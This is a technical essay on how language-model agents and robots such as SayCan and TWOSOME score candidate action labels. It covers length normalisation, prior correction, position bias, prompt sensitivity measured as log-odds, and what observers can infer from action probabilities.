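A simpler mistake is to apply the softmax to the probabilities instead of their logarithms. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) points out that this makes all the shares nearly equal when the probabilities are small. In the kitchen step, serving would get 12.54% and every other action about 12.5%.

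### Synonyms, rare wordings and labels inside labels

Even with a correction for length, a label can lose much of its probability to its synonyms. In an example from Holtzman and colleagues, when GPT-3 explains why a bar closed, "it was 3:30AM" is roughly 55 times less likely than "it was 3 AM".

A designer can list several wordings of each action and add up their string probabilities. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* describes the ideal version, which compares whole groups of synonyms. In practice, the sum covers only the wordings the designer thought of, and each one takes more computation.

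Holtzman and colleagues instead divide each label's probability by its prior probability, meaning the probability it has when the question is missing. For a robot that would be

$$\frac{P(\text{label} \mid \text{prompt with the request})}{P(\text{label} \mid \text{lead-in alone, such as "I would: 1."})}$$

In an invented example, "find a sponge" has a probability of 0.0060 after a request about a spill and 0.0003 without the request, a ratio of 20. "Fetch the dishcloth" is a rarer phrase, with probabilities of 0.0015 and 0.00005, but its ratio is 30, so the robot chooses it. Dividing by the probability without the request also helps long labels, because length lowers both probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that length normalisation works for a related reason. Tokens in a typical vocabulary are about equally frequent, so counting a label's tokens gives a rough estimate of how improbable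 the label is without the request.

They tested the scores on multiple-choice questions. These are some of the accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model.

| Test | Raw | Per token | Divided by prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenBookQA, science | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy, school science | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

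Dividing by the prior was best or tied for best on 10 of the 16 sets of questions, so it was the best single choice, but it did much worse than other methods on some sets. Holtzman and colleagues explain the result on ARC Easy by noting that its correct answers are often stock phrases, which makes the prior useful evidence. The same could be true of a robot. If "go to the table" is likely before anyone has asked for anything, that may be because it is so often the right action.

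People who test language models have settled for choosing a scoring method for each test. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, does this. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses raw scores for one test, divides by the number of characters for five, and divides by the prior for three. A robot's designer would have to compare these methods on the robot's own labels.

Another problem arises when one label is the beginning of another. Suppose a robot has the skills "go to the table" and "go to the table by the window". The string probability of the first includes every way the text might continue, so the second can never have a higher raw score. Say the first has probability 0.10. In 20% of those cases the text stops there, and in 70% it continues with "by the window", after which it stops 90% of the time. Without an end marker, the labels score 0.10 and 0.07. If the model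 must also produce an end marker, such as a comma or a line break, they score 0.02 and 0.063, and the longer label correctly ranks first. End markers also make the labels mutually exclusive, which *CollabFlow*'s lemma requires. The labels in Tan and colleagues' tables have no end markers, though in the kitchen step above no label is the beginning of another.

### Letters instead of labels

Ren and colleagues' lettered options avoid both the length problem and the competition between wordings. But a model may favour a particular letter or place in the list. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a letter bias, which could arise because "A" is more common in English text than "D", from a position bias, such as favouring the last option. It found that some models avoid D, but its test couldn't separate the two causes. According to *GYROval* (2026),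 researchers still dispute the direction of the bias but not its size.

Which position a model favours seems to depend on the model. *SCOPE* (2025) found that versions of ChatGPT and LLaMA chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last. The test closest to a robot's situation is in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), where models chose between two software tools. When both descriptions were neutral, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek chose the first tool in 80% to 97% of trials, and Claude chose it in 21%. Order had the most effect when the descriptions gave no reason to prefer either tool. A robot that sees two equally suitable sponges faces a similar choice.

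The bias is smaller when one option is clearly right. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eight models about 14,000 exam questions four times, placing the correct answer at A, then B, C and D. They measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Answering at once | At once, after five examples | After "Let's think step by step" |
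|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Position had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 when its extended reasoning mode was on. Scoring letters straight after the prompt corresponds to answering immediately, which is usually worse. A system can instead generate some reasoning first and then score the letters. The jump after five examples also matters for robots, because prompts like SayCan's contain many examples. Li and colleagues suggest that an uneven mix of letters among the example answers may add to the bias, and a designer can easily balance the mix.

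*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that shuffling the options on questions from the American law school entrance exam changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of frontier models' results and made no significant difference to accuracy. These findings cover only the top choice, and a letter's probability can shift without changing which letter is chosen. Such shifts matter to any system that uses the probability itself, as Ren and colleagues' does when it decides whether to ask for help.

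The bias returns when the list of options is long. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models between 5 and 160 numbered options and scored each option by the summed log-probability of its number. As the list grew, early options scored highest more often and accuracy fell, mainly because the correct option's score dropped while the wrong options' scores stayed fairly stable. The pattern persisted when the numbering was reversed, which suggests that it didn't arise because a number like 142 can take more tokens than 7. Combining results from several shuffled orders raised accuracy by about 20 points at 160 options on two sets of questions, as did picking winners within small groups before a final round.

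Shuffling also works on short lists. The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D for 22 of 50 questions. On a separate set, asking each question with its options in three different orders and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.2%, although the gain came from only two changed answers. For a robot, three orders would mean three runs of the model per step, far fewer than the fifty needed to score fifty labels one at a time.

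### Which score for which use

Anyone who publishes action probabilities should say which score they used to calculate them. Depending on the score, the kitchen agent looks either 90% certain to serve the bowl or close to undecided among five actions, even though the token probabilities are the same.

| Use | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Finding the chance that the model would write exactly this label | Sum of token log-probabilities, with an end marker |
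| Training whose equations contain that chance | The same sum, over every wording that counts as the action |
| Taking the top action when labels are about equally long | The same sum, since averaging would add little |
| Taking the top action when lengths differ widely | Average per word, after a check against raw scores on steps with a known answer |
| Drawing actions at random while the agent learns | Shares from the average per word, with training applied to those same shares |
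| Multiplying by affordances | Raw scores with labels of similar length, or averages with a fresh check of the balance between the two parts |
| Comparing common labels with oddly worded ones | Probability divided by the label's prior |
| Choosing from a short list with a capable model | Letters, over several orders and preferably after some reasoning |

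## How does a change in the prompt show up in the action probabilities?

Tan and colleagues argue for TWOSOME on the grounds that a designer who edits the prompt can see how much the action probabilities change. Their evidence is an appendix of 34 tables. Each table covers one moment in a kitchen or household task and lists every candidate action's token probabilities and its share of the probability under three scores. All the numbers come from one model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, before any training on the tasks.

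Thirty-three of the tables follow four successful runs step by step, so the prompt changes because the situation has changed. Only one table repeats a situation with different wording. None covers an agent that generates its actions, and Tan and colleagues didn't ask any users to predict what an edit would do. The tables can therefore show that an edit affects the scores, but not that the effect is easier to see or predict than it would be with generation.

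### One reworded sentence

In the repeated situation, the agent is standing in a kitchen and wants to enjoy chips and milk in front of the TV. The two prompts differ only in whether they describe the chips and milk as "not within your immediate reach" or "not close to you". The skill labeled "Reach for the chips" walks the agent over to the chips, so it is a sensible first action under either wording.

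| Candidate action | Raw, "reach" wording | Raw, "close" wording | Per word, "reach" wording | Per word, "close" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach for the chips | 79.94% | 61.26% | 31.77% | 26.82% |
| reach for the milk | 6.05% | 4.96% | 16.66% | 14.31% |
| walk to the bathroom | 7.62% | 16.21% | 17.66% | 19.24% |
| walk to the living room | 4.13% | 11.26% | 20.89% | 24.45% |
| walk to the bedroom | 2.26% | 6.30% | 13.02% | 15.19% |

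The token probabilities show where the drop comes from. LLaMA splits "chips" into "ch" and "ips".

| Token | "Reach" wording | "Close" wording | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach | 16.71% | 6.48% | −0.95 |
| for | 48.00% | 23.32% | −0.72 |
| the | 53.21% | 64.79% | +0.20 |
| ch | 72.95% | 74.24% | +0.02 |
| ips | 99.96% | 99.94% | 0.00 |

The changes add up to −1.45, so the label's string probability fell to less than a quarter of what it was. Almost all of the drop came from "reach" and "for". The edit made the model less likely to use that verb, but had almost no effect on how likely chips were to follow "reach for the".

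The share for "walk to the living room" rose from 4.13% to 11.26% even though its string probability fell by 17%. Its share rose only because the probability of "reach for the chips" fell much further. The five labels together went from 3.9% of the model's probability to 1.2%, so the edit mainly moved probability to text that isn't on the list. A designer who saw only the shares might wrongly conclude that the new wording made "walk to the living room" more probable.

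### Reporting the effect as log-odds

A fall from 79.94% to 61.26% depends on which other actions happen to be on the list. A better measure compares two actions at a time. The odds of action *a* against action *b* are the ratio of their probabilities, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. The effect of an edit is the change in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(a)}{P_{\text{new}}(b)} - \log\frac{P_{\text{old}}(a)}{P_{\text{old}}(b)}$$

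With the raw scores, the odds of the chips against the living room fell from 19.4:1 to 5.4:1. The log-odds fell from 2.96 to 1.69, a change of −1.27. Adding or removing a third candidate wouldn't alter this change, because the total that the software divides by cancels out. The change can also be calculated from the tokens as the −1.45 for the chips label minus the −0.19 for the living-room label, allowing for rounding.

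| "Reach for the chips" against | Old odds | New odds | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk to the living room | 19.4 | 5.4 | −1.27 |
| walk to the bathroom | 10.5 | 3.8 | −1.02 |
| reach for the milk | 13.2 | 12.4 | −0.07 |

The last row shows that the odds between chips and milk hardly changed, because both actions share the words "reach for the". This confirms that the edit changed the verb's probability.

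Anyone who reports a change in log-odds also has to say which score they used, because dividing by the number of words shrinks the first change from −1.27 to −0.33.

### A new fact that doesn't change the choice

Later in a different task, the agent is holding a pancake in front of a microwave. One prompt describes the microwave as not opened, and the next, after the agent has opened it, describes it as opened. The candidates are the same seven actions, and the right one is now to put the pancake in. (The first prompt misspells "opened" as "opend", which may have had a small effect of its own.)

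| Candidate action | Raw, closed | Raw, open | Per word, closed | Per word, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open the microwave | 98.70% | 79.13% | 54.14% | 33.88% |
| put the pancake in the microwave | 0.23% | 7.33% | 22.34% | 32.27% |
| close the microwave | 1.06% | 13.44% | 11.96% | 18.76% |

Every change is in the right direction, and the odds of opening the microwave against putting the pancake in fell from about 430:1 to 11:1, a change of −3.7 in log-odds. But "open the microwave" still ranks first on every score, so an agent that always takes the top action would try to open a microwave that is already open. The edit would have had to change the log-odds by about −6.1 to make the two actions equally likely.

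This pair also shows why percentage points are a poor measure of an edit's strength. The probability of opening the microwave fell by 19.6 points and that of reaching for the chips by 18.7, but the odds against all the other candidates combined fell by a factor of 20 for the microwave and only 2.5 for the chips.

TWOSOME samples each action according to its share of the probability, so a prompt that gives only partial control over those shares is more useful there than in a system that always takes the top action. With per-word scores, TWOSOME would choose the correct action about a third of the time at this step. Tan and colleagues rely on training to improve the choice further, and they interpret the wrong ranking as reflecting the limits of the 7-billion-parameter model.

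Some edits do change which action ranks first. Earlier in the same task, the agent has nothing in its hand, and walking to the pancake has a raw share of 80.76%. When the prompt describes the pancake as already in its hand, that share falls to 26.78%, and "move to the microwave" rises from 16.37% to 65.89%. This time the verb, "reach", had the same probability in both prompts, 1.31%. The drop came from the first token of "pancake", which went from 14.72% to 2.52%, as one would hope when the new fact is about the pancake.

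### Four principles, and whether they inform the model

Tan and colleagues draw four principles for writing prompts from their tables:

1. The description of the situation should run on into the label, so it ends with words like "you should" or "your next step is to".
2. Labels need their articles. "Pick up the tomato" works better than "pick up tomato", in which "tomato" becomes extremely unlikely.
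3. The nouns of preferred actions should appear in the description, several times if necessary, because language models favour words that the prompt already contains.
4. One action can have different labels in different situations. When the agent is holding a bowl, "pick up the tomato" can become "put the tomato in the plate".

The first two are about good English and remove penalties unrelated to the choice, much like SayCan's rule about "a" and "an". The other two are more questionable because they let the designer move a particular action up the ranking.

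Repeating a noun in the prompt can give the model useful information, make it more likely to repeat the word, or, often, both. In the salad task, the agent sees only part of the kitchen and the bowl is out of sight at the start, so the prompt describes the task as serving "a bowl only containing chopped tomato and lettuce". The phrase is useful because the salad has to go in a bowl, but Tan and colleagues note that it also raises the probability of "serve". Serving too early is a common mistake in their tables.

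The number of times the prompt mentions an item only partly explains the probability of picking it up. The opening prompt mentions the tomato and lettuce twice each and the onion once. The probability is 73.79% for the tomato, 14.88% for the lettuce and 10.58% for the onion, so the second mention seems to have raised the lettuce's probability only slightly. Leaving an item out of the prompt has a much bigger effect. Two steps later, the prompt no longer mentions the onion, and the probability of picking it up falls to 0.01%, although the agent could still do it.

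The chips example looks like echo, because both wordings give the same fact about where the food is. If anything, "not within your immediate reach" is a reason not to reach, yet it makes "reach" more than twice as likely. Tan and colleagues say they used "reach" in both the prompt and the action to raise the action's probability. A designer who does this has to know the right action beforehand, so the model contributes little to the decision.

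Repetition may also contribute to the microwave problem, because both prompts contain a form of "open" shortly before the model scores "open the microwave". A sentence like "the microwave door is ajar" would state the same fact without using "open", and could show how much of the 79.13% is due to the repetition.

Changing a label can also make an action unlikely when the agent needs it. Tan and colleagues wrote "take the empty bowl" instead of "take the bowl" so that the agent wouldn't pick up the bowl and serve it at the very start. This works because "empty" is very unlikely after "take the". But once the tomato and lettuce are chopped, the agent needs the bowl, and "empty" still has a probability of only 0.09%. The right action then gets a raw share of 0.54%. They use the same trick for pointless actions, such as "chop nothing", though they point out that a designer could leave these off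 the list.

Small changes to labels can have very large effects. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the answers to multiple-choice questions. Replacing one Spanish answer about inheritance with a shorter, more natural phrase raised its log-probability from −19.2 to −11.7, making it about 1,800 times as likely, with no change to the question. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) needed players that started a simple two-action game with different probabilities of choosing each action. It tested all 325 pairs of capital letters as names for the two actions and used the pairs that brought the first action's probability closest to 75%, 50% or 25%. Going from 25% to 75% is a change of 2.2 in log-odds, which is larger than the change from rewording the sentence in the chips example.

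The fourth principle therefore weakens scoring's main advantage. If the labels change along with the prompt, the options are no longer fixed, and the designer can't attribute a change in the probabilities to the prompt alone.

### Examples in the prompt

SayCan's prompt contains a description and worked examples, and Ahn and colleagues measured how many examples it needs. Testing in real kitchens was too slow, so they wrote a text-only simulator and ran it on 50 instructions. For each instruction, the simulator takes the correct solution, makes up affordances that fit both, adds some distracting ones, and checks whether SayCan finds the solution.

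| Examples in the prompt | Correct plans, including "done" at the end | Correct plans, ignoring "done" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 52% |
| 1 | 64% | 74% |
| 2 | 68% | 76% |
| 4 | 82% | 84% |
| 8 | 80% | 80% |
| 17 | 88% | 88% |

Without examples, SayCan got the steps right about half the time but rarely stopped. A single example fixed most of that by showing how a plan ends, so the early gains are mostly about format. Each instruction counts for two percentage points, so the dip at eight examples is one plan and the rise from four examples to 17 is three. Most of the failures with four examples were on long tasks.

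The examples also influence the choice of object. Ahn and colleagues warn that if too many of them involve apples, the scores for apples will be wrong in other tasks. This is the same effect as in the third principle, but here it is unwanted. They don't measure how strong it is. Numbering the steps, putting each on its own line, and writing the prompt as a conversation all helped.

They are less worried about how users phrase their requests. The robot conditions on the request but never scores it, so a spelling mistake there doesn't penalise any particular label. However, a request can still favour labels that share its words.

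### Sensitivity to harmless rewording

Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, tested how much users' phrasing matters. They reworded each of 226 instructions for a simulated household in 29 ways, which gave 6,554 new instructions with the same meaning. Every agent lost between 21% and 52% of its original success rate. One 7-billion-parameter model, trained by reinforcement learning on the standard wording, fell from a 95.8% success rate to 61.8%.

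Synonyms for objects, such as "novel" for "book", caused most of the damage. The models usually knew what the synonyms meant. When Kim and colleagues gave the trained 7-billion-parameter models the full list of object labels and asked which one matched, they were right nearly 80% of the time. In the household, they typically completed fewer than 20% of tasks with synonyms, often because they found the right object but didn't pick it up. Before the agent gets the instruction, the proposed remedy replaces the user's word with the closest label seen so far. This raised the 61.8% to 77.4%, which suggests that repeating a label's word in the request can help.

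Those agents generate their actions, whereas Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, tested agents that choose by scoring, with probabilities averaged per token. They wrote the same information in four prompt formats: plain sections, the same sections in a different order, tags like those in a web page, and ordinary prose. After training on the first format, two models completed over 90% of household tasks in that format, but success dropped by about 30% with the prose version. Giving the agents a list of valid actions did not prevent this, because they could still rank the wrong action highest.

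Aissi and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors for each prompt. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Different situations in the same format had a similarity of about 0.99, while the same situation in different formats had between 0.38 and 0.54, so the models were grouping prompts more by format than by content. Adding a training term that pulled together the vectors for each situation raised the similarity between formats to at least 0.81. On a fifth format not used in training, success was between 76% and 92% with the extra term, compared with 66% to 80% after ordinary training on all four formats.

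Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. Treat a token's log-probability as a function *f* of the prompt's vector *x*. For a small change to *x′*, the effect is at most about

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \lesssim \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert \times \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

The first factor is how steeply the log-probability changes, and the second is how far apart the two prompts are inside the model. If prompts with the same meaning are far apart, the limit is too high to guarantee much. Liu and Chu found that the limit correlates strongly with measured sensitivity, although a high limit doesn't prove that the actual effect is large. They also found that the template around a question usually influences the scores more than the question itself does, and in a robot's prompt the designer writes that template.

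Some tests find no reliable effect from rewording the prompt. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models whether to deal first with a living being or with an object. One model reworded 285 questions, and 262 remained after two others checked that nothing important had changed. None of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift. Older and smaller models seem to do worse. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter models lost between 6 and 10 percentage points of accuracy on reworded science questions. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, though, and rewording is less likely to change a choice when one option is clearly preferred.

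A model's actions can also stay stable because it ignores the instruction. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) describes a test of ten robot models that turn images and instructions directly into movement. Changes to the instruction lowered their scores by 14 to 50 points, and much of the robustness that remained came from models ignoring the instruction. A test therefore needs some instruction edits that should change the action as well as some that shouldn't.

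The results also depend on who does the rewording. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran two tests of robots' sensitivity to language, which gave conflicting results. In Jeung, Yoon and colleagues' *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (2026), rewording the goal was enough to change some success-judging models' judgment of the same robot behaviour from failure to success.

### Testing a prompt change

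Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a useful model for such a test in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. Their agent moves through a grid, writing out its reasoning before choosing left, right, up or down. They stopped it at 240 points in its reasoning, added one sentence, and read the probabilities of the four moves. When the sentence asserted that the second-ranked move was correct, that move nearly always became the most probable if the agent had been less than 95% confident in its first choice. If the agent had been more than 95% confident, this happened 62.5% of the time.

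A neutral sentence that named no move still changed the top action in 9.6% of cases. Without that control, a designer might take a change of this size as evidence that an edit had worked. But the persuasive sentence names a move and the neutral one doesn't, so some of the persuasive sentence's effect could come from naming the move rather than arguing for it. A sentence asserting that the same move is *wrong* would help separate these effects.

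For a robot, the test could go like this:

1. Collect a fixed set of situations, perhaps 50, and keep the candidates, their labels and the affordances the same throughout. For each situation, write down which action the edit should favour, and over which rival.
2. Score every situation with the old prompt and the new one. Record the change in log-odds between the two actions, and whether the top action changed.
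3. Score several rewordings of the old prompt that keep its meaning, after someone has checked that they do. The spread of these results shows how much the scores move for no good reason.
4. Add two controls for echo. One gives the new fact without using any words from the labels, and the other uses those words without giving the fact.
5. Report how often the edit moved the log-odds in the predicted direction, how large the change was compared with the rewordings, and how often it changed the action.

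Tan and colleagues' tables allow a rough comparison between rewording a prompt and adding a fact to it. The chips edit, a harmless rewording, moved the log-odds by up to 1.29 (for the chips against walking to the bedroom). The microwave edit, which adds a fact, moved them by 3.7, about three times as much. So the model probably responded to the fact, although one rewording in another situation is a weak basis for comparison. If the microwave edit had moved the log-odds by only 1, the change in wording alone could have explained the shift.

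The same test takes more work on an agent that generates its actions. A scoring agent gives practically the same probabilities each time it gets the same prompt, so one reading per prompt is enough. With a generating agent, the tester has to estimate the probabilities by counting how often each action appears in repeated replies. A tester would need about 90 replies to each prompt to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 61% at the usual 5% significance level. Rare actions need many more, because an action with a probability of 0.23%, like putting the pancake into the closed microwave, would appear about once in 435 replies.

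A small sample of replies can easily mislead. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested generating agents ten times with each wording of a prompt. In one scenario, a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. The gap between the two rewordings is far too large to be chance. But the difference between 60% and 100% could be chance, because six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

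The tester also has to decide which replies count as the same action. In the chips example, the five labels account for only 3.9% of the model's probability, so most free replies would use other wording, such as "get the chips". Software or a person would have to group them by action. If the model's log-probabilities are available, the tester can score the labels directly, but this measures how the model ranks a list that the generating agent doesn't use.

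Scoring loses part of its advantage if the model reasons before it scores, because the probabilities depend on the reasoning, which is generated text and differs from run to run. In Okcu and colleagues' grid, the move that the agent finally made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter, and the most probable move changed six times on average before it settled. To test a prompt edit on such an agent, the designer needs repeated runs too, though each run still gives a probability for every action instead of a single reply.

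## What can an observer learn from the action probabilities?

SayCan computes a language score and an affordance for every label before the robot moves, so showing them to a person takes almost no extra work. Ahn and colleagues plot both numbers and their product for the leading labels at each step. They call the system interpretable because a user can see which options the robot rejected, and whether a rejected option had a low language score, which marks it as useless, or a low affordance, which marks it as impossible for the robot.

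### Near misses and runners-up

The scores show how close the robot came to doing something else, while a finished plan lists only the winning skills. In one of Ahn and colleagues' examples, the robot has to fetch two sodas. After it delivers the first, the language score could have ended the task, and only the affordances kept the robot going. In another, a nine-step plan narrowly avoids stopping at step five. Both plans worked, but a developer who saw the scores would know that a small change might break them.

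Second-ranked actions are harder to interpret. Google Research's online demonstration shows the top five labels at each step. For the spilled orange soda, "find an orange soda" ranked second to the sponge, with a score of 0.14. For a user who has just worked out and wants a drink and a snack, "find an apple" ranked second to the water, with 0.19. Finding a soda would have been a mistake, but the apple was the snack, and the robot went to find it four steps later. Because the two scores are similar, an observer has to know the task to tell whether a second-ranked action is wrong or is a step that could be done in a different order.

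The winning label always appears as 1.00, so a user sees how far ahead it was but not how much probability it had. A winning label with 90% of the model's probability would look the same as one with 2%.

### Which part was wrong?

SayCan keeps the language-model and affordance scores separate, so its developers can trace a bad plan to one of them. Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances. SayCan produced only 16 wrong plans in the mock kitchen, so those percentages represent roughly ten plans and six, and reassigning a single plan would change each share by about six percentage points.

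They don't explain how they divided the errors. One workable rule is to replace the affordances with their true values and check whether SayCan would then have chosen correctly. Suppose the sponge is the correct choice, with a language score of 0.50 and an affordance of 0.60, while the orange soda has 0.40 and 0.90. The soda wins by 0.36 to 0.30. If both objects are within easy reach, both affordances should be close to 1, and the sponge would then win, so the affordances caused the error. If the soda had also had the higher language score, correcting the affordances wouldn't have helped.

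An error caused by one part of the system is sometimes easier to fix in another. When SayCan stops too early, the language model has scored "done" too high, but the designer could lower the affordance of "done", which is set by hand to 0.1, instead of changing the model.

A generated plan that begins "find an orange soda" gives a developer much less information about why the model chose that action than the action probabilities would. The model may have misread the request or assumed that there was no sponge.

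### Predicting behaviour from scores

SayCan's developers chose which examples to display. A stronger test is whether action scores can predict something the observer doesn't already know. *Agent Behavior Maps* applies this test to 100 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It uses ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text.

1. Two of the models attempt 250 tasks, which gives 500 recorded runs containing 10,388 actions.
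2. Each of the 100 models receives the history before every recorded action and computes the log-probability of that action. It doesn't choose or carry out anything.
3. The software subtracts each model's own average from its log-probabilities. This is called centring.
4. The distance between two models is the typical difference between their centred scores.

In symbols, if *cₐ,ₜ* is model A's centred score for action *t* and there are *M* actions, the distance between A and B is

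$$D_{AB}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\left(c_{A,t}-c_{B,t}\right)^2}$$

Here is an invented example with three recorded actions.

| Recorded action | A | B | C | A, centred | B, centred | C, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open the fridge | −1 | −3 | −4 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| take the tomato | −2 | −4 | −4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| open the fridge again | −6 | −8 | −1 | −3 | −3 | 2 |

Model B gives every action a lower probability than Model A does, but both rank the actions in the same order, so the distance between them is 0. Model C gives the pointless repetition the highest probability, and its distance from Model A is 3.6.

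The software predicts a model's success rate by averaging the rates of the nearest models on the map, without using the model's own rate. On 50 new ALFWorld tasks, the predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true success rates, and the typical error was 9 percentage points. The correlation was 0.63 for predictions from the number of parameters and 0.20 for predictions from the average log-probability, which centring removes. The pattern of probabilities across actions therefore predicts success much better than a model's general level of confidence in the recorded actions.

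The same ALFWorld scores were less useful for predicting success elsewhere. The last column uses a regression on the centred scores instead of the nearest models.

| Tasks | Model size | Nearest models | Regression on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| TextWorld, text games | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BFCL, calling software functions | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MiniWoB++, web pages | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

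Knowing a model's size is more useful for predicting its behaviour on web pages than knowing how it scores household actions. Someone who wants to predict a robot's behaviour should probably record actions from that robot's own tasks.

An observer can also use the scores to learn how an agent works, beyond how often it succeeds. In ALFWorld, a model's action sequences were more like those of its five nearest neighbours on the map than those of the five models with the closest success rates. Neighbours were still similar after the researchers excluded models from the same family.

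The distances are much worse at measuring how different two agents are. The researchers ran the agents for eight models and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between each pair's courses of action. The map ranked the 28 pairs almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But it typically overestimated the divergence by a factor of 7.5, and a version that added up each run's scores before comparing models overestimated it by a factor of 74. Recording more runs didn't help.

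### How added components move the scores

An agent includes software around its language model, often called a harness, that controls how much history the model receives and whether it writes a plan or some reasoning before it acts. *Agent Behavior Maps* also measures how each of these components affects the scores, using recorded airline customer-service tasks and 12 models.

| Added component | Typical change in the average log-probability of a recorded action |
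|---|---|
| Retrieving relevant older history | +9.6 |
| Summarising older history | +3.5 |
| Rewriting the plan at every step | −4.2 |
| Writing reasoning before the action | −6.2 |

A change of −6.2 makes a recorded action about 500 times less likely. The same model can therefore give very different action probabilities in two harnesses, so a paper that reports these probabilities needs to describe the harness. The drop doesn't mean that reasoning makes the agent worse, because other agents took the recorded actions, and a model that has just written its own plan is probably less likely to choose the same ones.

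The researchers then tested whether the effects of two components add up. On the airline tasks, they nearly did. The combined shift was usually about as large as predicted and pointed in a similar direction (a median cosine of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Combining planning with reasoning produced a shift only 74% as large as predicted, perhaps because their functions overlap. In ALFWorld, adding the effects was hardly better than predicting no shift. A designer who has measured two prompt changes separately therefore can't safely infer their combined effect.

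### What the scores leave out

A 0.88 correlation across models concerns average success over many tasks, so a user can't use it to predict whether the next action will work. A model with a high average still makes some bad choices. The user would need separate data to check calibration, which is whether options scored at 90% are right nine times in ten.

An observer also can't tell from the scores whether the model has understood the scene. In the grid world of Okcu and colleagues, the agent sometimes walked into a wall. In three cases they examined, the same model correctly answered that the way was blocked when they asked it separately. They also looked at 682 moments when the agent's preferred move changed during its reasoning. Its answers to six questions about the grid switched between right and wrong at only 14 of those moments. A change in the action probabilities is therefore weak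 evidence that the model has noticed something new.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) reports a similar gap in a simulated file system. The agent had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone, while background events kept changing the locks. Without any reasoning, 49% of one model's attempted moves or deletions were on locked files. When a correct table of the locks was placed directly before the command, the model answered questions about the locks almost perfectly, but 32% of its attempts were still on locked files. When the model wrote its own reasoning, the rate was 6%.

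To find out why an agent prefers an action, some researchers look at the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes before producing its output. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of a Llama 2 agent in ALFWorld and a simulated science laboratory. The classifiers could distinguish steps leading to success from those leading to failure. They could therefore show an observer where an attempt is going wrong before it ends, but not why. Estimating a quantity from the activations is also easier than using it to control the agent. Okcu and colleagues could estimate from the activations how settled the agent's choice was, but changing the activations to favour a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random change.

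### Scores that follow an explanation

When a request involves negation or some inference, Ahn and colleagues have the model write an explanation before it scores the labels. If a user wants a more filling snack, for example, the model writes that it will bring the multigrain chips. Ahn and colleagues show a few successes but don't report a success rate for this variant.

In the online demonstration, which uses this variant, the runners-up mostly score close to zero. When the explanation names the multigrain chips, "find the multigrain chips" gets 1.00 and nothing else exceeds 0.03. The runners-up also get no more than 0.03 in a request with three parts, where the explanation is only that the robot will "do one and then the other". Their low scores alone therefore don't show that the explanation made the decision. We can't tell how much each explanation contributed without scores for the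 same requests with no explanation.

In any case, the scores depend on one explanation that the model happened to write. Let *x* be the prompt, *e* an explanation and *a* an action. The probability that the whole system takes the action is

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_e P(e\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,e)$$

This assumes that the system samples both the explanation and the action, as *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes for agents that reason before acting. If the system always takes the top-ranked action instead, the last term is 1 when *a* ranks first after that explanation and 0 otherwise.

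Suppose a user asks for something to drink. In 60% of cases the model writes that it will bring water, and "find a water" then has a probability of 0.98. In the other 40% it writes that it will bring a lime soda, and "find a water" then has a probability of 0.02. The overall probability of "find a water" is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.596, but a display that uses only one explanation shows either 0.98 or 0.02.

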